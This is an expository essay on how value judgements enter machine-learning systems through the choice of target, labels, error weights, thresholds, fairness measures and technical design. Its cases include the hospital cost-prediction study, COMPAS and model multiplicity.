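Outsiders can seldom study such a product, because the maker keeps it secret. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to by working with a large academic hospital that used it, and they had no contact with the maker until they had finished. The hospital's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. It included the claims that went into the software, the scores that came out, and what each patient later cost. The researchers could link these to medical records with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, and so compare what the software predicted with what the hospital wanted to know.

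Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Yet the two groups had about the same subsequent costs at a given score. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The software predicted costs, its target, about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it against costs would have found little wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that a model can satisfy criteria for fairness between groups and still predict the wrong quantity.

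Care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still lack transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

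To see how much the choice of target matters, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
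| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers took the original ranking and kept replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% therefore measures how far the original ranking was from treating equally ill patients equally, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from a new target.

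The table also shows why the problem was easy to miss. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a simple test of a proposed target, which is to check whether it predicts related outcomes. Cost passes this test, since the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had more than three times their share of chronic conditions. Cost was also a conventional choice. The programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare the ten leading products. A reasonable team could have chosen either cost or illness, so the choice involved a value judgment.

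Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from the same score bands. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. They then tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

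### Who supplies the labels

Chronic conditions are a better stand-in for need than cost, but the data include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how often conditions go unrecorded, using UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Of the people whose blood was in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

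Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Some models learned from doctors' recorded diagnoses and others from the blood tests, with the same inputs. When each model could pick 10% of the undiagnosed people, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with blood results in the diabetes range, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia. The two kinds of model had learned from different groups of people, which could explain part of this gap, so the researchers also kept the group the same and added the blood-test cases to the diagnosed ones. The models trained on diagnoses alone still found 8 to 20% fewer cases.

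For diabetes, the whole difference between the models was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. But to do this, the second model selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of them had blood test results in the diabetes range. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed case against an unnecessary test. The blood test is also an imperfect standard, because some South Asian and Black people have higher readings than white people with the same blood sugar, and because one reading does not establish a diagnosis.

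### How to settle disagreement

When no record or blood test exists, companies often pay people to label examples, and the labellers disagree. The usual remedy is to ask several people about each example and keep the majority's answer. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions under which majority voting gives the best possible estimate of the true label. Their result assumes that a true label exists, which is reasonable when people are judging whether a photograph shows a cat, but less so when they are judging whether a joke is hateful.

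*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. The labellers also marked the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about such a post, the two people marked substantially overlapping words, so their disagreement seems to come from different views of what counts as hate speech rather than from carelessness.

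A model trained on the majority's labels was right on 80% of the unanimous posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong on the hateful-or-offensive posts, it gave its answers an average probability of 0.71. Training on the proportion of votes instead made no significant difference to accuracy. A third model, which learned each labeller's judgements separately and then averaged them, was less confident in its mistakes, at 0.50, but even less accurate on disputed posts. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so these scores don't measure whether a model has learned what the minority thought. The study had only three labellers per post and no information about who they were, so it can't be used to tell whether the people outvoted came from any particular group.

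Other results are mixed. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), grouping labellers who tend to agree and modelling each group gave better results than majority voting across several datasets. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, methods that kept the disagreement made a reliable difference to the overall match with the labellers in only five of 16 comparisons. They mostly brought predictions closer to the labellers on contested comments and took them further away on the others. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) instead infers the rules that under-represented groups seem to apply when judging harmful content, and adds them to the majority's. The added rules can only make a verdict stricter, so this protects people who find more things harmful but not people who think the majority bans too much.

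### Who gets into the table

Teams also choose whose cases to learn from. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease. An early version predicted test results well, but its accuracy figures did not reveal that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, while the clinic would use the model on everybody. When the interviewee realised this, the team could find no way around the problem and gave up the project.

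A team may also filter its data by removing some of the cases. The makers of the C4 web text used a filter meant to remove harmful material, but many filters only make the data usable. Jeong and colleagues kept 186,449 of UK Biobank's 502,367 participants because they needed people with unbroken family-doctor records for at least the year before enrolment. Otherwise, they could not have told whether a person had no diagnosis or the record of it was missing. But such a rule may leave out people who have recently moved or lost touch with their doctor, and a hospital that trained a model on the remaining patients would learn less about the people left out.

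### Recovering these choices afterwards

There is a good case that the values in a problem formulation are easy to identify. Designers can usually explain what they wanted, why they translated it into a particular target, and what the alternatives were. If an employer says that "good" meant high sales, anyone can see what the definition leaves out, even if the employer never thought of it as a value judgement. The CarCorp study supports this, since interviews and field notes were enough to reconstruct every substitution. But one of the researchers was working at the company at the time, an advantage few investigators will have.

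The answers may also be disappointingly practical. At CarCorp the reasons were mostly missing data, cost and the difficulty of the prediction. If asked which values lay behind the 500 cut-off, the team would have talked about overlapping score ranges. But a practical reason can still be useful to a reader who knows the field. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. A critic who learned in 2015 that the hospital software predicted costs could therefore have guessed that it would disadvantage Black patients. Knowing the target would not have been enough to guess the size of the gap, or that a different target would nearly double the share of Black patients.

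Sometimes even the direction is hard to guess. Jeong and colleagues found that, within five years of enrolment, doctors had recorded previously unrecorded anaemia 14 percentage points more often in non-white participants than in white ones, and 11 points more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Many people would expect doctors to overlook anaemia more often in poor and non-white patients, and an investigator who reasoned only from the choice of label would have got the direction wrong.

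Checking whether a label matches the quantity it stands for requires a measurement that does not depend on the label. Ordinary testing is not enough because, as Passi and Barocas explain, a model that repeats mistakes in its training data scores well if the test data contains the same mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records to compare with costs, and Jeong and colleagues had blood tests to compare with diagnoses. Hospitals are well placed to make such comparisons, but according to one survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 44% had checked for bias on local data.

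Developers often publish neither their reasons nor basic facts about the data. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries for 691 devices that the American regulator had cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information about the people in the supporting studies, and 53.3% gave no sample size. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found some improvement among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, but only 15.5% of the summaries gave race or ethnicity. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked for public documentation on 14 medical products and found a description of the labelling procedure for three. The makers may have better private records, in which case they or a court could work out a system's values,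 but a patient could not.

### Writing the reasons down

It would help if developers kept a record as they worked. Guerdan and colleagues found that existing aids usually start only after a team has fixed the target. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) propose a method that begins earlier, in which developers answer eight questions and give their reasons for each answer. The first three questions are what the model is meant to achieve, what would be good examples of the desired behaviour, and which features of those examples are relevant. Later questions cover technical choices such as the type of model. The answers amount to a prediction of how the model should behave, and recording them is like registering the design of an experiment before running it. If the model later behaves badly, a reader can check whether the design was wrong or the developers failed to carry it out.

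If the developers of the hospital software had used this method, they would have written "find the patients with the greatest need" next to "learn from patients' costs", and someone might have noticed the mismatch. Enni and Assent illustrate the method with a fictitious image-recognition system and invent the developers' reasons. Their example therefore shows what a finished record looks like, but gives no evidence that a busy team would write an honest one or that the record would change anyone's mind.

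A similar exercise provides a little evidence. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* tried out a questionnaire on three medical AI tools, covering their purpose, data, ethics and recommended use. The tools scored 67%, 67% and 59% for how fully the answers supplied the requested information. Major obstacles included business constraints and limited information about data from outside sources. The developers could not have supplied the missing information about that data by being more candid. The best time to ask people about their labels is while they are labelling. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention a practice called reflexive annotation, in which labellers add a note on how their own position influenced their choice.

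Even a complete set of reasons doesn't show what would have happened under the target the team rejected. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive tool that shows this to managers and others without technical training. The user defines two targets for a hiring model using real psychometric test results, and the tool builds a model for each and displays how they differ in fairness and performance. A hospital could compare cost and illness as targets in the same way if it had measured both.

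## How the training objective and the decision threshold weigh errors

Even with a well-chosen target, a model will make some mistakes, such as flagging a healthy patient or missing a sick one. A team that wants fewer mistakes of one kind usually has to accept more of the other. Philosophers use "inductive risk" to mean the risk of making a harmful mistake when drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Richard Rudner had made the main argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

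Many philosophers at the time accepted that values affect which problems scientists study, but thought evidence alone should decide whether to accept a result. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces this division to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the day. Rudner argued that the division fails. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who checks a drug for a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the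 question in those terms.

Douglas later extended the argument from the final conclusion to earlier steps of research, such as choosing a method or interpreting data. A machine-learning team takes many such steps before its model makes any prediction about a real person.

### Error costs in the objective

One of these steps is to decide how heavily the training objective penalises each kind of mistake. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, gives the example of a bank that wants a model to accept or reject loan applicants. The bank can lose business by rejecting someone who would have repaid, or lose money by accepting someone who does not. The builders can assign a penalty to each kind of mistake, and training then minimises the total penalty instead of the number of mistakes. A bank that wants to grow will put the higher penalty on rejecting good customers,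 while a cautious bank will put it on accepting bad ones, so the two could train on the same records and end up with different models. Karaca concludes that modellers cannot determine the penalties from the data and have to make a social value judgement.

Many teams never assign weights to the two kinds of error, so training treats them as equally bad and in effect aims for the highest accuracy. This default works poorly when one outcome is rare. If one patient in 100 has cancer, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate and misses every case. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* treats the pursuit of accuracy as a stance on values even when developers are unaware of taking one. The default doesn't show that the developers think a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary test, since they may just have left the setting alone.

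The accuracy a program needs also depends on its use. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, imagines a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be annoying but acceptable if the program switched on office lights, and unacceptable if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, similarly argues that designing programs to estimate whether an offender will reoffend involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision-making does.

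Data are always compatible with more than one conclusion, so every learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Johnson also makes the broader argument that these assumptions bring in social values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, replies that some arguments of this kind are too quick, because designers can have purely epistemic reasons for an assumption (reasons to do with getting the right answer), but agrees that other values come in when people put those reasons into practice. The argument about how to weigh errors does not depend on the broader claim, because a bank can learn from its records how often people with low savings default, but not how much it should mind turning away someone who would have repaid.

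### From costs to a threshold, and back

A team can also weigh errors after training, by choosing the threshold at which a prediction leads to action. Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability q of having a disease, and a hospital uses q to decide whom to scan. Let c_FP be the loss from a false positive (scanning a healthy patient) and c_FN the loss from a false negative (not scanning a sick patient). Assume for simplicity that correct decisions incur no loss.

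If the hospital scans the patient, it makes a mistake only if she is healthy, and the chance of that is 1 − q. The expected cost of scanning is therefore (1 − q) × c_FP. If the hospital does not scan her, the expected cost is q × c_FN. Scanning is the cheaper option when

(1 − q) × c_FP < q × c_FN

which rearranges to

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. For example, if 100 patients each have a probability of 0.2, scanning them all produces 80 needless scans, and scanning none of them produces 20 missed cases. With the four-to-one weighting, these outcomes are equally bad, so at 0.2 the hospital should be indifferent between scanning and not scanning.

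Correct decisions have downsides too. A correct diagnosis may lead to risky surgery, for example. The rule still works if c_FP stands for how much worse it is to scan a healthy patient than to leave her alone, and c_FN for how much worse it is to leave a sick patient alone than to scan her.

An investigator who knows only the threshold, t, can run the rule backwards:

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 0.2 gives a ratio of 4, and a threshold of 0.1 gives a ratio of 9. Using this ratio to infer a value that nobody wrote down depends on two assumptions, and either can easily be false.

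The scores have to be calibrated, which means that about 20% of patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. If only 10% do, the hospital is scanning nine healthy patients at the cut-off to find one sick one, as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless scan. The designers may have intended a ratio of four, in which case the threshold is good evidence of the intended value but poor evidence of the realised one.

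For the threshold to show how the designers weigh the two errors, they must also have chosen it to minimise expected cost. A hospital with capacity for 50 scans a week may instead scan the 50 patients with the highest scores. If the fiftieth has a score of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2, although nobody has compared a missed case with a needless scan. In a busier week the fiftieth patient may have a score of 0.3. The formula would then give a ratio of about 2.3, even though nobody at the hospital has changed their mind about how bad each error is.

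An investigator with several weeks of records could often tell the two cases apart, because a limit on places makes the threshold move with demand. A cut-off defined as a share of patients, like the top 3% in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, also suggests limited places. The decision to pay for 50 scans rather than 100 reflects values too, but it weighs scans against other uses of the money, and the person who made it may never have heard of the model.

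It also matters whether the team has already weighted errors in the objective. Suppose the team multiplies the penalty by four for every training example of a sick patient. The model will then give higher scores. In the ideal case, a patient whose real probability is 0.2 gets a score of

(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

With a cut-off of 0.5, this model selects the same patients as an unweighted model with a cut-off of 0.2. Someone who saw only the cut-off would conclude that the hospital regards the two mistakes as equally bad. A calibration check would expose the problem, because only 20% of the patients with a score of 0.5 would be ill.

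### Why fairness measures force a choice

The calculation so far leaves out who suffers from each mistake, which is the central question in the dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 defendants with records of new arrests over the following two years. As Johnson recounts, the program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, it labelled white defendants low-risk more often than black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the makers' reply that "a given COMPAS score translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism" whatever the defendant's race.

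Both sides could be right about the figures. Alexandra Chouldechova explained how in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an equation that holds for any group of people and any tool that sorts them into high and low risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who have a new arrest.
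- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool did flag.

The equation follows from counting people. For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates, 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
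|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 70% have a new arrest) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but no new arrest | 150 | 90 |
| Everyone with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet people in Group A who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to get one as their counterparts in Group B. The designers could lower Group A's false positive rate to Group B's, but if they kept the PPV at 0.7, the tool would miss 70% of the people in Group A who are rearrested, up from 30%. This tradeoff disappears only if the base rates are equal or in extreme cases such as perfect prediction.

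In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate (FPR) about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The higher rate of missed reoffenders (FNR) among white defendants widens the gap further by lowering their FPR in the equation.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica chose to count 5 and above as high risk for this analysis, so the exact error rates depend partly on its choice of threshold. Moving the threshold would not have removed the conflict because, as Chouldechova points out, error rates must differ between the groups at any threshold where a high-risk label is equally reliable for both.

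Equal false positive rates are appealing because a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble may lose his liberty over a mistaken label. Johnson interprets the demand for them as an argument from inductive risk. The argument is that a false positive harms black defendants so much that the tool should require more confidence before flagging them. Johnson cites Clinton Castro's point that being black already brings disproportionate harm in the American criminal justice system. In the threshold rule, this means a higher c_FP for black defendants. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad for white defendants, their threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative for black defendants, theirs is 2/3. A black defendant and a white defendant who both have a probability of 0.6 would then get different labels, which many people would also call unfair.

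*Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The measure can improve without helping anybody. Suppose the police bring in another 500 people from Group A whom the tool correctly rates as low risk. Group A's false positive rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but the same 150 people are still wrongly rated high risk. Defenders of risk scores add that judges might make more biased decisions without them, and the equation applies to judges' predictions as much as to a program's.

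There are many measures to choose from besides these two. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, count more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and sort most of them into three families. Roughly, these require a tool to flag the same share of each group, make errors at the same rate in each group, or give scores that mean the same thing in each group. A useful but imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy all three. The paper also cites research in which people who better understood the equal-shares definition tended to like it less.

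An investigator can measure which of these definitions of fairness a system comes closest to satisfying, but the result doesn't show that its makers chose that definition. A model trained to predict as accurately as possible may produce scores that mean the same for each group, even if no one thought about fairness. Evidence that the team compared several definitions and rejected some would much more strongly suggest a deliberate choice.

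### Leaving the threshold to the user

Some philosophers think that scientists can avoid these judgements. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that whoever accepts a hypothesis must weigh how bad an error would be, but denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. He thought scientists should only say how probable a hypothesis is. Suppose tests on a sample make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis once and for all would therefore serve one of the users badly.

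A developer who followed Jeffrey would release calibrated probabilities and let each hospital put its own weights for errors into the threshold rule. Johnson notes that the makers of COMPAS describe their product in a similar way. Their guide describes the score as part of the assessment stage and leaves practitioners to interpret it and plan what to do. A judge might use the score to decide on bail, or a court might use it to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false alarm when offering help wastes some of that help but deprives nobody of their liberty, so a much lower threshold would be reasonable.

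Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Daniel Steel, whom Karaca quotes, makes Rudner's objection more concrete. To get a probability at all, a scientist has to accept some data, background knowledge and a statistical model, and mistakes about these also have consequences.

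A lending example illustrates Steel's point. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants will default. A model with no useful inputs gives everyone a default probability of 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. A second model, which adds savings as an input, gives 50 applicants a probability of 0.1 and the other 50 a probability of 0.3. It is also calibrated if 5 of the first 50 and 15 of the other 50 default. A lender who rejects anyone above 0.25 will reject nobody using the first model and half the applicants using the second. The lender chose the threshold, but the developer's choice of inputs determined who ended up above it. The choice of target also affects who ends up above the threshold, as does the choice between equally accurate models that make mistakes about different people.

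Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of value-free science, has a partial answer. He thinks that scientists should assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt. When several methods are available, they should try as many as they can, report what follows from each, and state the remaining uncertainty. The developer would then tell the lender that an applicant's chance of default is 0.2 on one set of inputs and 0.3 on another. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting one, and it leaves more of the decision to the lender. But a developer makes far too many choices to test every combination, and a loan officer may not know what to do with a range of probabilities. Developers also rely partly on know-how that they can't fully put into words.

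Someone also has to choose the form in which to report results. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. Eightfold's Match Score, for example, comes in half stars, so an employer cannot set a finer cut-off, and two candidates whom the model rates differently may get the same score.

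Even a well-reported probability may not leave the user as free to decide as Jeffrey wanted. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings and often widen sentencing disparities for marginalised groups. Most machine-learning systems also classify, rank or reject people automatically, so the developer or the buyer has already set a threshold. Jeffrey's proposal is still good where a person makes the final decision, and it would make that person's threshold easier to find and question. But the probabilities themselves would still depend on earlier value-laden choices.

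### Errors that the labels hide

Designers who keep good records can state how heavily the objective penalizes each type of error, explain the threshold and say which fairness measure they checked. These disclosures are incomplete, however, because the objective, the threshold and the fairness measure all rely on the labels, and biased labels hide errors here as they do in ordinary testing.

COMPAS is again a good example, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit a new offence. The police watch one group closely and arrest 300 of its offenders, but arrest only 200 in the other group. A perfect tool would flag all 800 offenders and nobody else. Measured against arrests, it would have 100 false positives among the 700 people without a new arrest in the closely watched group, a rate of 0.14. In the other group it would have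 200 among 800, a rate of 0.25. The tool would therefore look unfair to the less closely watched group. To equalise the two rates, the designers would have to flag innocent people in the closely watched group or stop flagging some offenders in the other.

A reader of a full and sincere account of this correction by the designers would learn that they valued equal false positive rates, but not that they had made the tool worse for innocent people. Discovering that would require evidence about offending that does not come from arrests. ProPublica's test was independent of the scores but not of policing. Once such evidence reveals a harm, investigators can often trace it to a particular design choice. But the harm will not appear among the designers' reasons for that choice if nobody could have predicted it at the time.

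Some researchers choose a fairness measure because they distrust the labels. Johnson discusses work by James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, who adjusted a tool so that its predictions had the same distribution for black and white defendants. They could not obtain data on actual crime rates and thought rearrest records encode bias against black people. They left policymakers and ethicists to evaluate the decision. Johnson doubts that the same remedy would suit every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men overall, so a tool that gave both sexes the same distribution of scores would probably overstate the risk women pose.

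## Architecture and other choices that look purely technical

Once a team has chosen the data, the target and the weight of each error, it still has to decide which architecture to use, how to prepare the inputs and how to test the result. The architecture is the model's structure, including the kind of formula it uses and, in a neural network, how the layers connect. Engineers usually make these decisions on technical grounds, often by keeping the default settings. Because the data rarely determine a single best model, these decisions can also affect what the finished model favours, though engineers may attribute that to the data alone.

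### Many models that are almost equally good

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers each give the right answer for 90 of the same 100 people. Their answers differ only where exactly one of them is wrong, so they can differ for as many as 20 people if their mistakes don't overlap, or for none if they are wrong about the same ten. With ten such models, each wrong about a different ten people, every one of the 100 would get a wrong answer from exactly one model.

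Computer scientists call this "model multiplicity" or the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives the general limit. If the best model's error rate is R and a rival's is at most ε higher, their predictions differ in at most 2R + ε of cases.

The researchers also measured the effect, using the COMPAS records that ProPublica had published. They trained their own simple scoring rules to predict new arrests, rather than examining COMPAS itself. The best rule had an error rate of 32.7%. Replacing it with another whose error rate was less than one percentage point higher would have changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of the rules within one point of the best would have given a different prediction. When the researchers predicted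 violent crime instead, this share was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

The rules can differ in ways people care about. The best rule took points off for being 46 or older but treated the youngest defendants almost the same as the middle group. Another rule with the same error rate also added points for being 25 or younger. The data ruled out thousands of worse rules but could not settle whether youth should count against a defendant. For someone near the cut-off, the result might depend on a software default or a random starting point. Choosing between the rules is therefore value-laden, even if nobody on the team had a view about young defendants.

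Teams can choose deliberately among equally accurate models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that such models often differ substantially in fairness, so a team that compares several may find a fairer one at little cost. But adding a fairness criterion may leave more than one model to choose from. When Marx and colleagues looked for the rules with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other defendants, 102 were still nearly tied.

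Whether the resulting decisions are arbitrary depends on how the word is defined. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the research, holds that conflicting predictions make decisions arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) calls a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition, no near-best model could be arbitrary. The definition may satisfy an employer, but it leaves out the applicant's purposes. *Allocation Multiplicity* does accept that using a single model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use at scale. If all employers buy the same software, they will all reject an applicant who narrowly misses its cutoff.

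Recent work suggests that models with similar accuracy sometimes disagree less than they could in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The models gave very different weights to the same facts, yet two picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of the people released in 2019. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time could agree as little as 54% of the time. These models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, and most of the cases they disagreed on were close to the cut-off.

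For about 30% of the Catalan prisoners, at least one of the 78 models gave a different answer from the rest. This share, not the 91%, is the closer comparison with the 44% for the COMPAS records. The true share may be higher, because Singh and Castillo collected only some of the possible good models. A similar shortcut gave Marx and colleagues 10% instead of 44%.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring model, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. Not everyone would accept that trade-off, but the choice to favour the prisoner is at least explicit.

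### Measuring the effects of technical choices

The effect of one technical choice may depend on the other choices a team makes. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to study this problem in their own research, by repeating an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied the method to fairness. The models used American census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine decisions, including whether to group ages into bands, which of four types of model to train and whether to drop small racial groups from the training data. This gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, they calculated the gaps between racial groups in true positive and false positive rates and took the larger gap as the fairness score. A score of 0 means no gap, and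 1 is the largest gap possible.

The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to accuracy, so a team that picked the most accurate version would have learned little about its fairness. The most influential decision was how to divide the records between training and testing. Engineers can do this at random or "stratify", which means giving both parts the same proportion of insured people, of each racial group, or of both. The researchers estimated that this decision alone explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and that its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31.3%. A cut-off that singled out 10% of people gave the least fair models when the team stratified by insurance, and the fairest on average with any other method. The type of model mattered little by itself, but the researchers trained each type with its default settings and note that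 other studies have found that such settings affect fairness.

Some of this effect may come from the measurement rather than the models, because how the records are divided also determines who is in the test. The score also compares every pair of racial groups, including a group that made up about 0.01% of the data. In a group that small, a mistake about one person can change the error rate a lot.

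Simson and colleagues then tested each model in 28 different ways without changing the model itself. Some tests compared white people with everyone else instead of comparing each group separately, and some included only people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another. A company could pick whichever test gives its model the best score, a practice the researchers call "fairness hacking", and someone who saw only the published score would not know.

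Two of these researchers have since helped to show that a common way of ranking decisions can mislead. The 2023 ranking came from a second model, which learned to predict the fairness score from the nine decisions. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) found that such models often fit the results poorly. They propose comparing versions that differ in only one decision. To judge the importance of stratifying, for example, researchers would hold the other eight decisions fixed, measure how much the score changes, and repeat this for every combination of the eight. The poor fit makes the 37.5% less certain but does not affect the range from 0 to 1, which does not depend on a second model. Researchers can also use the new method to look for the worst case, since a decision that is harmless on average may severely harm fairness in a few combinations.

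A technical choice can also do harm that barely shows in the usual figures. Compression makes a network smaller, for example by deleting its weakest connections, and an engineer who compresses a model to fit on a phone is probably thinking about memory. Suppose the compressed network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a kind of picture that makes up 1% of the total, and stays the same on the rest. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

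### The values of a research field

Engineers could check who bears such losses, but their field has mostly rewarded other things. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019, and marked each sentence that presented a property as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and only two mentioned any possible negative effect.

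The papers consistently measured performance as average correctness, with every case weighted equally. By that measure, a compressed network that fails on rare cases can look almost as good as the original. Of the papers that cited efficiency as a strength, only 15% cited needing few resources. Researchers more often wanted efficiency so they could train larger models. Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% to 55%.

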